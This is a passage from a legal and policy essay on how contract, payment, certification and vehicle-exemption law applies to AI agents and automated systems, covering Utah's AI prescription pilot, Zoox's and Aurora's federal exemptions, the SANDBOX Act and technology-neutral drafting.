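Suppose a retailer's pricing agent misreads a spreadsheet and offers 500 laptops at $12 each instead of $1,200. A buyer's agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error, then accepts. Nobody at either company sees the exchange until the next day.

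The *Quoine* majority's test is hard to apply here. The engineers who trained the buyer's AI model knew nothing about laptops or this retailer. The employee who set up the agent told it to find good prices, which doesn't suggest any intent to exploit a mistake. If only their knowledge counts, the buyer may keep the laptops, even though the mistake is noted in its own records.

Article 8 of the model law offers a better starting point, although UNCITRAL made it optional. The buyer can't rely on the retailer's offer if the retailer could not reasonably have expected its system to make it, and the buyer knew or should have known that the retailer did not expect it. A court could apply this test without having to find a programmer. It is unclear, though, what a buyer "should have known" if it had arranged never to look at its agent's records. A country that adopts Article 8 could add that a company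 is taken to know whatever those records contain, much as the law often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. This would also remove the advantage of leaving the records unread.

### When an agent pays

EU payment law calls for evidence that the customer intended the individual payment, so a customer's advance agreement is often not enough. Under the current rules, a customer who pays electronically must normally pass strong customer authentication (SCA), which requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; has, such as a phone; or is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

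An AI agent has no fingerprint to authorize a payment with. A customer could give the agent a password and access to the codes on their phone, but this would show only that some program had obtained both, and a thief's program might do the same. The customer could instead approve every payment, but this would lead to the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed among users of its coding agent.

The link to an amount and payee is even harder to reconcile with agents. Someone who asks an agent on Monday to buy the cheapest train ticket to Lyon for under €120 doesn't yet know the price or the seller. Exemptions for small payments and trusted payees may help with weekly groceries, but not with open-ended shopping.

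In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) argues that the EU's new Payment Services Regulation will not let agent developers use the rules for merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as a gym's monthly charge, where the customer authenticates once and the merchant then collects payments on its own. A customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment. The regulation also requires the customer to give standing permission to the merchant being paid, whereas people normally give it to the agent. A customer could still give a particular shop standing permission, but would usually have to pass strong customer authentication (SCA) when setting it up online.

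His reading seems right for purchases that a customer requests. The case is less obvious when an agent orders coffee because the cupboard is nearly empty, but it would still fail if the customer gave permission only to the agent.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The regulation was not yet law in early November. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so the current rules will govern agents until at least 2028.

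The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has raised more questions about AI agents than it has answered. In October 2026 it planned a framework that would cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it issued guidance telling firms to work out what an agent may do and what consents exist, and to decide for themselves whether to accept payments from agents at all (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

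Part of the solution may come from EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes its work on a way for banks and merchants to see what a customer authorised an agent to do. If the traveller to Lyon authenticated a limit of €120, a purpose and an expiry date, the bank could check the agent's payment against them. Those terms would be good evidence of the traveller's intention, though weaker than approval of a specific ticket.

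If an AI agent buys a customer a ticket for the wrong day, it is unclear who pays. EU law generally makes a bank refund payments that the customer did not authorise. Here the customer authorised the agent to buy a ticket, but not for that day. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (March 2026) listed authorisation and liability among the unsettled questions.

### A lawyer, an executive and a prescriber

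People also sign to certify that something is true or appropriate. The main reason for requiring these signatures is usually to make the signer check, but how much the signer must check varies widely.

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every paper filed in a federal civil case. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. In 1989 the Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility personal and nondelegable.

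In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, partly because the lawyers kept defending the cases after the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

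Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify that they have reviewed every annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood. Congress did not expect a chief financial officer to examine every invoice, but both officers must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent and catch errors, and that they have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days.

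A prescriber's signature concerns a single patient. US federal rules on controlled drugs, such as opioids, let a secretary prepare the prescription, but the practitioner must sign it and is responsible for any defects. To sign electronically, the practitioner must provide two of the same three kinds of evidence as SCA, which are something they know, something they have and a biometric such as a fingerprint. This proves who signed, but not that the signer thought about the patient. For most other drugs, state law determines who may prescribe.

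| | Lawyer (Rule 11) | Executive (section 302) | Prescriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer vouches for | This document's arguments and factual claims | The whole report, and the controls behind it | This drug for this patient |
| Who may do the underlying work | Anyone, but the signer must make a reasonable inquiry | Employees and software, subject to controls | Staff may prepare the prescription, but the prescriber decides |
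| Errors the certificate tolerates | Reasonable mistakes, but not unchecked citations | Errors too small to matter to investors | Reasonable errors of clinical judgement |
| Whether testing the system could replace checking each item | Only in part | Largely, since the law already relies on controls | Possibly for routine renewals, if exceptions reach a clinician |

### Utah's prescription renewals

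In January 2026 Utah began testing that last possibility with a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. That provider has already judged the drug suitable, so the system has to decide only whether it still is.

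The Stanford summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy conditions. The state did not declare the software a doctor. The article itself describes two of the safeguards: physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients, and some cases go automatically to a human.

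Utah's promise not to punish removes a legal obstacle but doesn't settle who vouches for a prescription renewal. The promise binds the state, but it can't waive federal law, which requires a pharmacy to have a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe. It is doubtful that a promise not to punish amounts to a licence.

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 180 of 250 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 16 of those recommendations.

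Sixteen disagreements would not necessarily mean 16 dangerous renewals, since a physician might have wanted a blood test first. Two physicians given the same file would also sometimes disagree, and interpreting the pilot's 91% agreement rate requires knowing how often. The rate may overstate the system's performance, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If they saw the system's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have raised the rate further. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

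The results also come from a phase when doctors still reviewed cases. These results are useful evidence about whether to remove the doctors, but they can't show how the system performs without them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also considered whether the system should have access to a patient's existing medical record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is a reasonable comparison, but a clinician who knows the patient may remember something the patient forgets to tell the software, such as a recent fall. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the pilot blindsided them. They could have told the state what they expect a prescriber to check.

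### Can anyone honestly certify an agent's work?

A certificate is a statement of fact, so a signer who certifies "I have reviewed these entries" without reading them has made a false statement. If an agent takes 60,000 actions a month, one person can't realistically review them all. If the law still requires that person's certification, they will probably sign without reviewing the entries, and they will be easy to blame when something goes wrong.

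The usual reply is that executives already certify work they did not personally check. The chief financial officer of a large company may sign accounts that summarise millions of transactions, and can do so honestly because section 302 covers the officer's review, knowledge and controls rather than each transaction. The same approach could work for an agent if somebody tests it regularly and the certificate describes those tests.

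Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it. Suppose an agent records two million invoices, worth $200 each on average, and auditors find no errors in a random sample of 600. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong, which still allows nearly 10,000 errors. If each error misstated an invoice by $200, the total would be at most about $2 million out of $400 million, and some of the errors might cancel out. Investors might reasonably accept that. But a low error rate does not help a patient who receives a dangerous prescription renewal, and a court does not excuse an invented case because the other citations are real.

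Lawyers can simply check each case they cite. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes under three and a half hours. Where a person can still check each item in a reasonable time, there is little reason to let them certify a process instead.

Internal controls may also work less well for agents than for employees. A common control is to have one person enter a payment and another approve it, on the assumption that they are unlikely to make the same mistake or join in the same fraud. Two copies of the same AI model do not provide that independence, because they may share the same weaknesses. Agents also change faster than most finance departments, so an evaluation from September is weak evidence about a model installed in October, even if it falls within the 90 days that section 302 allows. A company that relies on controls should therefore repeat the tests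 after each significant update, and have a person or a different system approve the payments an agent enters.

A certificate limited to the signer's knowledge can also reward ignorance. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. He argued in his defence that subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

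An executive whose agents do the accounts could make much the same claim, and it might more often be true. Section 302 partly guards against this by making officers responsible for controls that bring important information to them. A certificate for agents' work needs the same duty and specific claims that an outsider can test, such as the date of the last evaluation, the sample size and the number of errors found.

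## Obtaining an exemption, and why applications stall

American carmakers normally certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and sell cars without prior approval. NHTSA investigates later if it doubts a certification. A manufacturer that can't certify that a vehicle meets every standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption.

Between 2018 and 2025, GM, Ford, Nuro and Zoox filed five petitions for driverless vehicles that lacked some of the required equipment. NHTSA granted two, and the companies withdrew the other three while waiting for a decision. FMCSA turned down truck companies that wanted to replace warning triangles, but reversed that decision within a year.

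### How a carmaker gets an exemption

The procedure is in Part 555 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress allows an exemption on any of four grounds, which NHTSA's *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2022) sets out:

- Hardship. Obeying the standard would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. Only companies that make 10,000 vehicles a year or fewer can use this ground.
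- A new safety feature. The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard requires.
- Low emissions. The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Overall safety. The standard would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

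The process then has five steps.

1. The manufacturer applies. It lists the requirements it wants to escape, gives evidence for its chosen ground, and explains why an exemption would be in the public interest.
2. NHTSA studies the application and may ask for more information.
3. NHTSA publishes a notice and invites public comments, usually for 30 days.
4. NHTSA decides and publishes its reasons. Besides accepting the ground, it must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. It can attach any terms it considers appropriate.
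5. The exemption expires after two years, or three for hardship, unless NHTSA renews it. Except in hardship cases, it covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

The equivalence test checks whether an exempted product is at least as safe as one that obeys the rule, and it differs between the grounds. The safety-feature ground compares a feature with the standard it replaces. The overall-safety ground compares whole vehicles, so a manufacturer can offset a weakness in one place with a strength in another. The low-emission ground is looser still because it allows some loss of safety. A robotaxi can qualify for it by being electric, which is unrelated to how well its software drives. Nuro used this ground, and GM combined it with the overall-safety ground in 2022.

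The cap limits the damage a bad vehicle can do, but it also makes a purpose-built vehicle expensive. Suppose a robotaxi costs $500 million to design and prepare for production. A two-year exemption allows 5,000 vehicles, so that work would add $100,000 to the cost of each one, before the cost of parts. A company that adds sensors to an ordinary car with a steering wheel avoids both the cap and the petition.

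### Five petitions

| Applicant and vehicle | Filed | Comments opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM: a robotaxi based on the Chevrolet Bolt | January 2018 | March 2019 | GM withdrew it in 2020 |
| Nuro: a small delivery vehicle with no room for people | October 2018 | March 2019 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 |
| Ford: a vehicle for rides and deliveries | July 2021 | July 2022 | Ford withdrew it after closing Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in October 2022 |
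| GM: the Cruise Origin, with facing seats and no manual controls | 17 February 2022 | 21 July 2022 | GM withdrew it in 2024 |
| Zoox: a robotaxi with facing seats and no manual controls | 22 August 2025 | 11 March 2026 | NHTSA granted it from 31 July 2026 |

Nuro's application was the easiest case. Its vehicle drove at no more than 25 miles an hour and had no occupants to protect, so Nuro needed exemptions only from rules on mirrors, the windshield and the rear-view camera. NHTSA still took about 16 months to grant them.

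The three withdrawals are harder to interpret, because each company had also changed its plans. GM moved from the converted Bolt to the Origin, Ford gave up on Argo, and GM stopped work on the Origin in July 2024. Delay may have contributed to GM's decision to stop work on the Origin. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that switching to the next Bolt would remove the regulatory uncertainty the Origin faced because of its design, though she also mentioned lower costs.

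### Zoox certified first and asked later

Zoox, which Amazon owns, first claimed that it needed no exemption. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified its robotaxi as compliant with the federal standards, although the vehicle had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 (Korosec, 2025, *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*).

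Zoox's claim was weak on at least one point. The standards required a foot-operated brake, and NHTSA had already told Google that it could not remove that requirement through interpretation. When Zoox finally requested an exemption, it still maintained that it had certified the vehicle under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA disagreed.

On 4 August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a demonstration exemption under a separate programme for research and testing. NHTSA required the company to remove or cover any statement that the vehicle complied with all the standards, and then closed the investigation. Zoox could keep giving rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco as part of its testing, but it needed a Part 555 exemption to charge for them, which it applied for 18 days later.

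The GM and Zoox cases give competitors little reason to ask permission first. GM asked and never got an answer. Zoox asserted compliance, drove on public roads during a 29-month investigation, and eventually received an exemption, although NHTSA could have ordered a recall or sought penalties.

The application took 343 days, 201 of them before NHTSA invited comments. Some of that time was spent on questions, which Zoox answered on 15 January. The docket listed with the decision (NHTSA, 2026) contains those answers and further documents of 28 January, including a guide for emergency crews. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, the notice drew 120 comments.

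The exemption runs until 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windshield wipers, mirrors and crash protection. Zoox relied on the overall-safety ground, which refers to "selling" a vehicle. Zoox is not allowed to sell its robotaxis to the public, but NHTSA interprets "selling" to include other commercial deployment. Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge fares (Carrier Management, 2026).

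NHTSA also attached Operational Authorizations, which are operating terms it can change by letter as the technology matures, without starting a new Part 555 proceeding. For example, it might keep the robotaxis off certain roads at first and allow them there later. It has promised to publish these letters. Such terms let an agency approve an application before it is sure about everything, but the public, which commented in the spring of 2026, may get no formal chance to comment on a later expansion.

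Other terms concern supervision. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, according to *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026). Carscoops (2026) adds that Zoox's remote operators must be in the United States, that the company must publish a map of where it operates, and that the government can withdraw the exemption over a serious safety problem.

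Most of these terms have little to do with the eight standards. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent performance requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The federal standards do not yet test that. NHTSA therefore used an exemption from rules about pedals and mirrors to supervise the driving software. A Waymo with a steering wheel needs no exemption, so NHTSA cannot supervise its software this way, regardless of how well it drives.

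### The warning triangles

The trucking case began with a joint application by Aurora and Waymo, which was then developing trucks as well as robotaxis. They asked for five years' permission to use flashing amber beacons on the truck's cab instead of warning triangles. FMCSA invited comments on 9 March 2023 and received 51. Twenty-five supported the request, 25 raised concerns, and one was neutral.

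FMCSA may exempt a truck company from a rule if the exemption would "likely achieve" at least the same level of safety as the rule. The applicants offered two studies from 2022. In one, which Waymo paid for, Virginia Tech researchers had 48 people drive past stopped trucks on a test track. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted.

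FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) gives the agency's reasons in detail, and several are convincing.

The application was vague about the equipment. The two applicants asked for permission for themselves and other "similarly situated companies" to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness". If FMCSA had agreed, it would have approved lights it had never seen for use on the trucks of unidentified companies.

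Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. Drivers who moved over may therefore have been reacting to the truck rather than to the beacon or the triangles. A truck is hard to miss on a straight road in daylight, so the two devices could look equivalent because neither made any difference.

The position of the beacons also matters. On a divided highway the farthest triangle stands 200 feet behind the truck, while a beacon on the cab may be 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear end. To warn a motorist as early as the triangle does, the beacon must be visible from about 260 feet farther away, a distance a car covers in just under three seconds at 65 miles an hour. A bright light on a straight road at night can be seen from that much farther away, but a curve, a hill or a tall trailer could hide it.

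FMCSA's use of the numbers was less convincing. On the curve at the test track in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons, and all 12 did with triangles. FMCSA called this significantly worse. But if three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck whichever device it used, all three would fall into the same group about 22% of the time by chance. Aurora's study included only about 64 minutes of beacon testing. Beacons drew slightly more responses overall, but slightly fewer in five of the eight combinations of road and lighting.

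These weaknesses hurt the applicants more than the agency, because the applicants had to show equivalence. A study too small to prove that beacons are worse can't prove that they are as good either. FMCSA invited a better application and suggested limiting it to a defined device, named companies and particular places.

### From a lawsuit to a five-year exemption

Aurora sued instead, in January 2025. It told the federal appeals court in Washington that FMCSA had asked it no further questions in nearly two years, FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking’s triangle-shaped problem goes to court* reports. It also challenged the rule itself, pointing out that the government had presented no data on the benefits of warning triangles when it wrote the rule in 1972, and that FMCSA had admitted it had never run an experiment on them. After the refusal, FMCSA planned an experiment with 256 drivers on a closed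 course.

The court never had to rule, because FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver in October 2025 and Aurora said it would drop the case, according to Truck Drivers US. Waivers are quicker than exemptions because FMCSA can grant them without public comment. Congress meant them for unique, short-lived events, but FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) provides for reissue at the end of each term unless a violation or safety problem has come up. A series of waivers can therefore serve as an exemption without public comment. FMCSA (2026) issued one such three-month waiver for 10 April to 9 July.

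The waiver's terms supply the detail that the first application lacked. They specify the colour, brightness and position of the beacons, require a second source of power, and keep the trucks mainly on Interstate highways. Another truck company can join by certifying under penalty of perjury that it will follow the terms, as Aurora's rival Kodiak did.

Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in 2026 and reported that, from October to January, 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly ten hours. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) records no faults in the beacons and no collisions while Aurora's trucks were stopped and using them. Aurora also resubmitted the two studies from 2022.

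FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Henry Cruz, 2026) lists the conditions. The beacons must start flashing within five minutes of a stop, where the waiver had allowed ten. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must report every year and report certain accidents within five days. Any company with equivalent trucks can use the exemption if it notifies FMCSA and shows that it meets the conditions.

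The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks, objected that the evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, lighting, traffic and road. Its members compete with driverless trucks, so they have an interest in the outcome. But FMCSA had raised much the same objections less than two years earlier, and as the table shows, the agency had new answers to only some of them.

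| FMCSA's objection in 2024 | What had changed by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The application did not define the beacons | FMCSA wrote a specification |
| Nobody had shown that a driverless truck would switch them on by itself | 34 trucks had done so, for nearly ten hours in total |
| The applicants gave no evidence on preventing a power failure | FMCSA required backup power, and Aurora reported no power problems |
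| Unknown companies could claim the exemption | They must notify FMCSA, show that they comply and file reports |
| No study included a truck without a warning device | Aurora relied on the same studies |
| The studies covered few curves, trailers or weather conditions | Aurora relied on the same studies, but limits on operation reduced the risk |

FMCSA also stressed in 2026 that with beacons, drivers don't have to walk into traffic to place triangles. It had given this benefit no weight in 2024 because that application mainly concerned trucks without a driver. The benefit was relevant to the new application, which also covered automated trucks with a person aboard, but it doesn't protect a motorist who comes round a bend behind a stopped truck with no one aboard.

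### Why the answers took so long

A legal deadline evidently does not determine how long an agency takes if the agency can miss it without consequences. NHTSA has no legal deadline for deciding a Part 555 petition, and GM waited about 14 months for the request for comments on its first petition. FMCSA must decide applications under the trucking statute within 180 days, but it took nearly two years to decide the 2023 application. In 2026, under the same statute, it granted an exemption 175 days after requesting comments.

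The equivalence test made the triangle case harder because Aurora had to match the performance of human drivers, and nobody in the case knew how often drivers put the triangles in the right places on time or how many crashes this prevents. A better study would have helped, and it needed only a third set of trials, with no device at all, to compare with the trials of triangles and beacons. The applicants did not run these trials, and the government had not run them in more than 50 years. However, Aurora passed the same test in 2026, so the test cannot fully explain the earlier difficulty.

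The waiver came before the exemption and supplied new data, but ten hours without a crash is almost no evidence about crashes. That record would not be surprising even if the beacons led to a crash every four hours on average, which is an absurdly high rate. The waiver is therefore weak support for the argument, common among companies, that they need an exemption to deploy and can only produce the evidence for one by deploying.

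Suppose trucks stopped on the road with triangles out have one crash per 10,000 hours. This rate is invented, but a realistic one would also be low. At that rate, being 95% confident that beacons were no worse would take about 30,000 hours of beacon use without a crash. Aurora's trucks used their beacons for about an hour per 50,000 miles, so 30,000 hours would take 1.5 billion miles, or 3,000 trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year for five years.

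So deployment can answer the question, but only after the exemption ends, and only on a scale that Aurora hopes to reach. The waiver did show that the lights switch on and keep working, but FMCSA could have learned that from a truck on a test track. The trap is more real for driving software, whose failures are rare and varied, but companies can test the software in cars with steering wheels, or under a demonstration exemption like Zoox's.

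Thin applications better explain the first refusal, since the applicants answered the public comments in two and a half pages and added no evidence. But they don't explain the wait. If FMCSA asked no questions, as Aurora says, it took nearly two years to raise defects that it could have raised by letter in the first month. NHTSA did question Zoox, so that delay had some use.

Agency caution is a plausible reason for stalled applications, but it is difficult to prove. Reporters will ask who approved an exemption if the exempted truck causes a pile-up, but nobody asks who delayed an exemption that might have prevented one. Officials therefore have a reason to leave a petition undecided, particularly as the applicant then has no decision to challenge in court. The three withdrawn petitions are consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that the companies lost interest.

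Politics best explains when FMCSA changed its answer to the truckers. It refused their request in the last weeks of the Biden administration and granted the waiver nine months into Trump's second term, before Aurora had any experience with the waiver to report. NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption under the title *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* (2026). The same package included updated guidance on Part 555 applications and an interim rule that lets exemptions cover vehicles built before the grant, which is useful to a company with an existing fleet.

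But the party in power doesn't explain every outcome. During Trump's first term, NHTSA granted Nuro's petition while GM's first petition stalled. The vehicles probably explain the difference, since a slow delivery vehicle raises few questions about crash protection, while GM's car would have carried passengers at city speeds. A friendly administration seems to help most when the technical questions are minor or the agency can address them through conditions, as FMCSA did with the beacons.

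That suggests the delay in the triangle case was largely avoidable. FMCSA had the legal power in 2024 to write the specification and reporting duties it wrote in 2025, and to limit the exemption to Interstates. Aurora could also have accepted the invitation to file a narrower application. Either step would have brought a decision sooner, but neither would have produced the missing comparison with an unmarked truck.

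### Did delay protect anyone?

The best argument for delay is the October 2023 crash in which a robotaxi from Cruise, GM's self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian. GM's petition for the Origin had been pending for more than 19 months by then. If NHTSA had granted it after a year, GM could have added up to 2,500 Origins to a fleet of about 950 cars. The Origins would presumably have run much the same software, so more vehicles would have had the flaw that the crash exposed.

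The delay also gave NHTSA time to learn about the applicant. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence the federal investigation. Part 555 depends heavily on what a company discloses about its own product, so the false report matters more than any gap in Cruise's test results. If NHTSA had approved the Origin in 2022, it would have relied on a company that later misled it.

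NHTSA's slowness over the Origin did not, however, keep Cruise's software off the road. The car that dragged the pedestrian was a Bolt, which had a steering wheel and pedals and so needed no exemption. California, not NHTSA, took away Cruise's permit. If the software was the danger, a review of missing pedals and mirrors was a poor defence against it and protected people mainly by accident. NHTSA could also have granted the exemption for a small fleet at first and suspended it after the crash.

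The Zoox case supports parts of both views. In June 2026, weeks before the exemption, one of its robotaxis drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas because it could not detect heavy smoke. Quartz (2026) reports that Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles. A fleet of 2,500 would have had about 24 times as many chances to repeat the mistake before the update. But Zoox found the problem by driving, and might have learned nothing about smoke from another year with no vehicles on the road. It could also correct every vehicle at once.

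The reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports comes from cars that needed no exemption, so slow petitions did not prevent it. This weakens a common argument for faster approval, which counts the injuries that safer cars would have prevented. The argument from the Cruise crash has the same weakness. The delay did limit the public's choice of vehicle designs. Cruise, for instance, had shown a version of the Origin that a wheelchair user could board without help. That loss is real, but it is much smaller than the harm to crash victims that advocates sometimes attribute to the delay.

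None of this shows that NHTSA's delay was a sensible precaution, because NHTSA could have kept the Origin off the road just as well by refusing the exemption and explaining why, and GM would then have known what to change.

### A general waiver law for AI

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would extend waivers to AI products across the federal government. A company would apply to OSTP, the White House science office, to have an agency's rule waived or modified, and OSTP would pass the request to the agency. The comparison below uses the bill as introduced.

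| | Part 555 (cars) | Trucking exemption | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NHTSA | FMCSA | The agency, with an appeal to OSTP |
| Main test | One of four grounds, plus the public interest | Likely at least as safe as the rule | Benefits and risks, after the company's precautions |
| Deadline | None | 180 days, without a penalty | 90 days, which the agency can extend; silence counts as no objection |
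| Longest single grant | Two years (three for hardship) | Five years | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten |

The bill addresses two causes of delay. An agency could no longer leave an application undecided indefinitely, and a company could ask OSTP to overrule an agency that was too cautious. GM would have received a decision on both its petitions, though not necessarily a favorable one.

In the triangle case, if the bill's deadline had applied to the 2023 application and FMCSA had missed it, the companies could have won permission for any beacon "of similar effectiveness", wherever they chose to mount it. An overworked agency would miss the deadline most often on long, technical or badly written applications, the ones that need the most attention. OSTP, which would hear the appeal, has policy staff but no test track, so it could tell that FMCSA was slow but not whether a driver coming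 round a bend would see the beacon.

The bill would also cover rules whose purpose is not physical safety, where equivalence is even harder to judge. A bank might seek a waiver to let an AI agent file suspicious activity reports without human review. The purpose of the reports is to catch criminals without troubling innocent customers, but nobody knows how many launderers human reviewers miss now. After two years, the bank could report that its agent had filed 40,000 reports without a complaint, but this would not show how many launderers the agent had missed, since they would not complain.

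## Writing technology-neutral rules

Exemptions expire, so a lasting fix requires rewriting the rule. The usual advice is to make it technology-neutral, so that it neither depends on nor favours a particular technology. Reed (2007) observes in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who give this advice use the term in several divergent senses. Most of them also mean neutrality between one machine and another, which does little for a rule that assumes a human.

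### Four aims under one name

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examines the slogan and the different aims it can express:

- Regulate effects rather than means. An emissions trading scheme makes carbon expensive without telling a power station how to emit less.
- Treat online and offline conduct alike. Fraud by email is still fraud.
- Don't favour one technology. A law on electronic signatures shouldn't require a particular kind of encryption.
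- Last over time. One of Koops's test cases is the constitutional right to secret communications. The Dutch constitution used to protect letters, telephone calls and telegrams by name, which left email in doubt until an amendment in 2022 substituted "telecommunications" for the last two.

These aims can conflict. A junk fax uses the recipient's paper and ink, while a junk email costs almost nothing to receive. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) therefore describes stricter limits on junk faxes as arguably appropriate. A law based on effects may thus have to treat two technologies differently.

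She also describes a conflict between writing a rule that will last and writing one that works now. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only known way to stop radio stations from interfering with each other was to give each its own frequency. Techniques that let stations share a frequency date from the 1940s. A rule that only banned interference would have suited these later techniques better, but in 1927 someone still had to assign the frequencies.

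People can want technology-neutral laws for opposite reasons. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, points out that those who want a law to last hope it will cover new products, while those who want room for innovation hope it won't. In the debate over the EU AI Act, civil society groups tended to stress making the law last, while the AI industry tended to stress room for innovation.

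Broad wording also makes a rule harder to follow. A company knows what to buy when a regulation requires a particular component. But if the regulation requires a result, a small company may have to guess how to achieve it, as Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) note in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*. Some regulations address this by listing examples of technology that would comply.

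Koops concludes that legislation should be abstract enough to last but clear enough to follow, and that the right balance depends on factors such as how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need to know what the law requires. He suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. This is more useful to a drafter than the slogan of technology neutrality, because a statute can set a broad duty while an agency revises a list of acceptable equipment.

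### Hidden assumptions about who does what

A law can avoid naming any technology and still depend on a particular way of organising the work. Reed (2007), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, examines four EU directives on data protection, databases, electronic signatures and electronic money. He finds them largely technology-neutral, but each contains what he calls an embedded business model.

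The EU's database directive gave special protection to anyone who invested substantially in "obtaining" the contents of a database. Its drafters assumed that database companies collect other people's data. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that money spent creating data doesn't count, so the British Horseracing Board, which had mostly created its own data, lost its protection against a betting company that had copied some of that data.

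The 1995 data protection directive assumed that an organisation decides centrally what personal data to process. But at a university, almost every academic makes such decisions. On a strict reading, each of them was a "controller", with a personal duty to notify the authorities and answer requests for data. Universities complied in form only, by filing notifications so broad that they told the public very little.

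The favouritism was sometimes deliberate. The e-money directive named no payment technology, but it barred e-money issuers from most other kinds of business. Reed traces this restriction mainly to a wish to keep a "level playing field" with banks. It put a company that wanted to add payments to an existing business at a disadvantage, whatever technology the company used.

US copyright law is a more ambitious attempt at neutrality. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and its definition of a public performance covers transmission "by means of any device or process", in the clause that Giblin and Ginsburg discuss. Brad Greenberg criticised this approach in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016). Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply, summarises his four objections:

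- Prediction. Congress couldn't know in 1976 what it would cost to apply copyright to the internet. It was like a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine.
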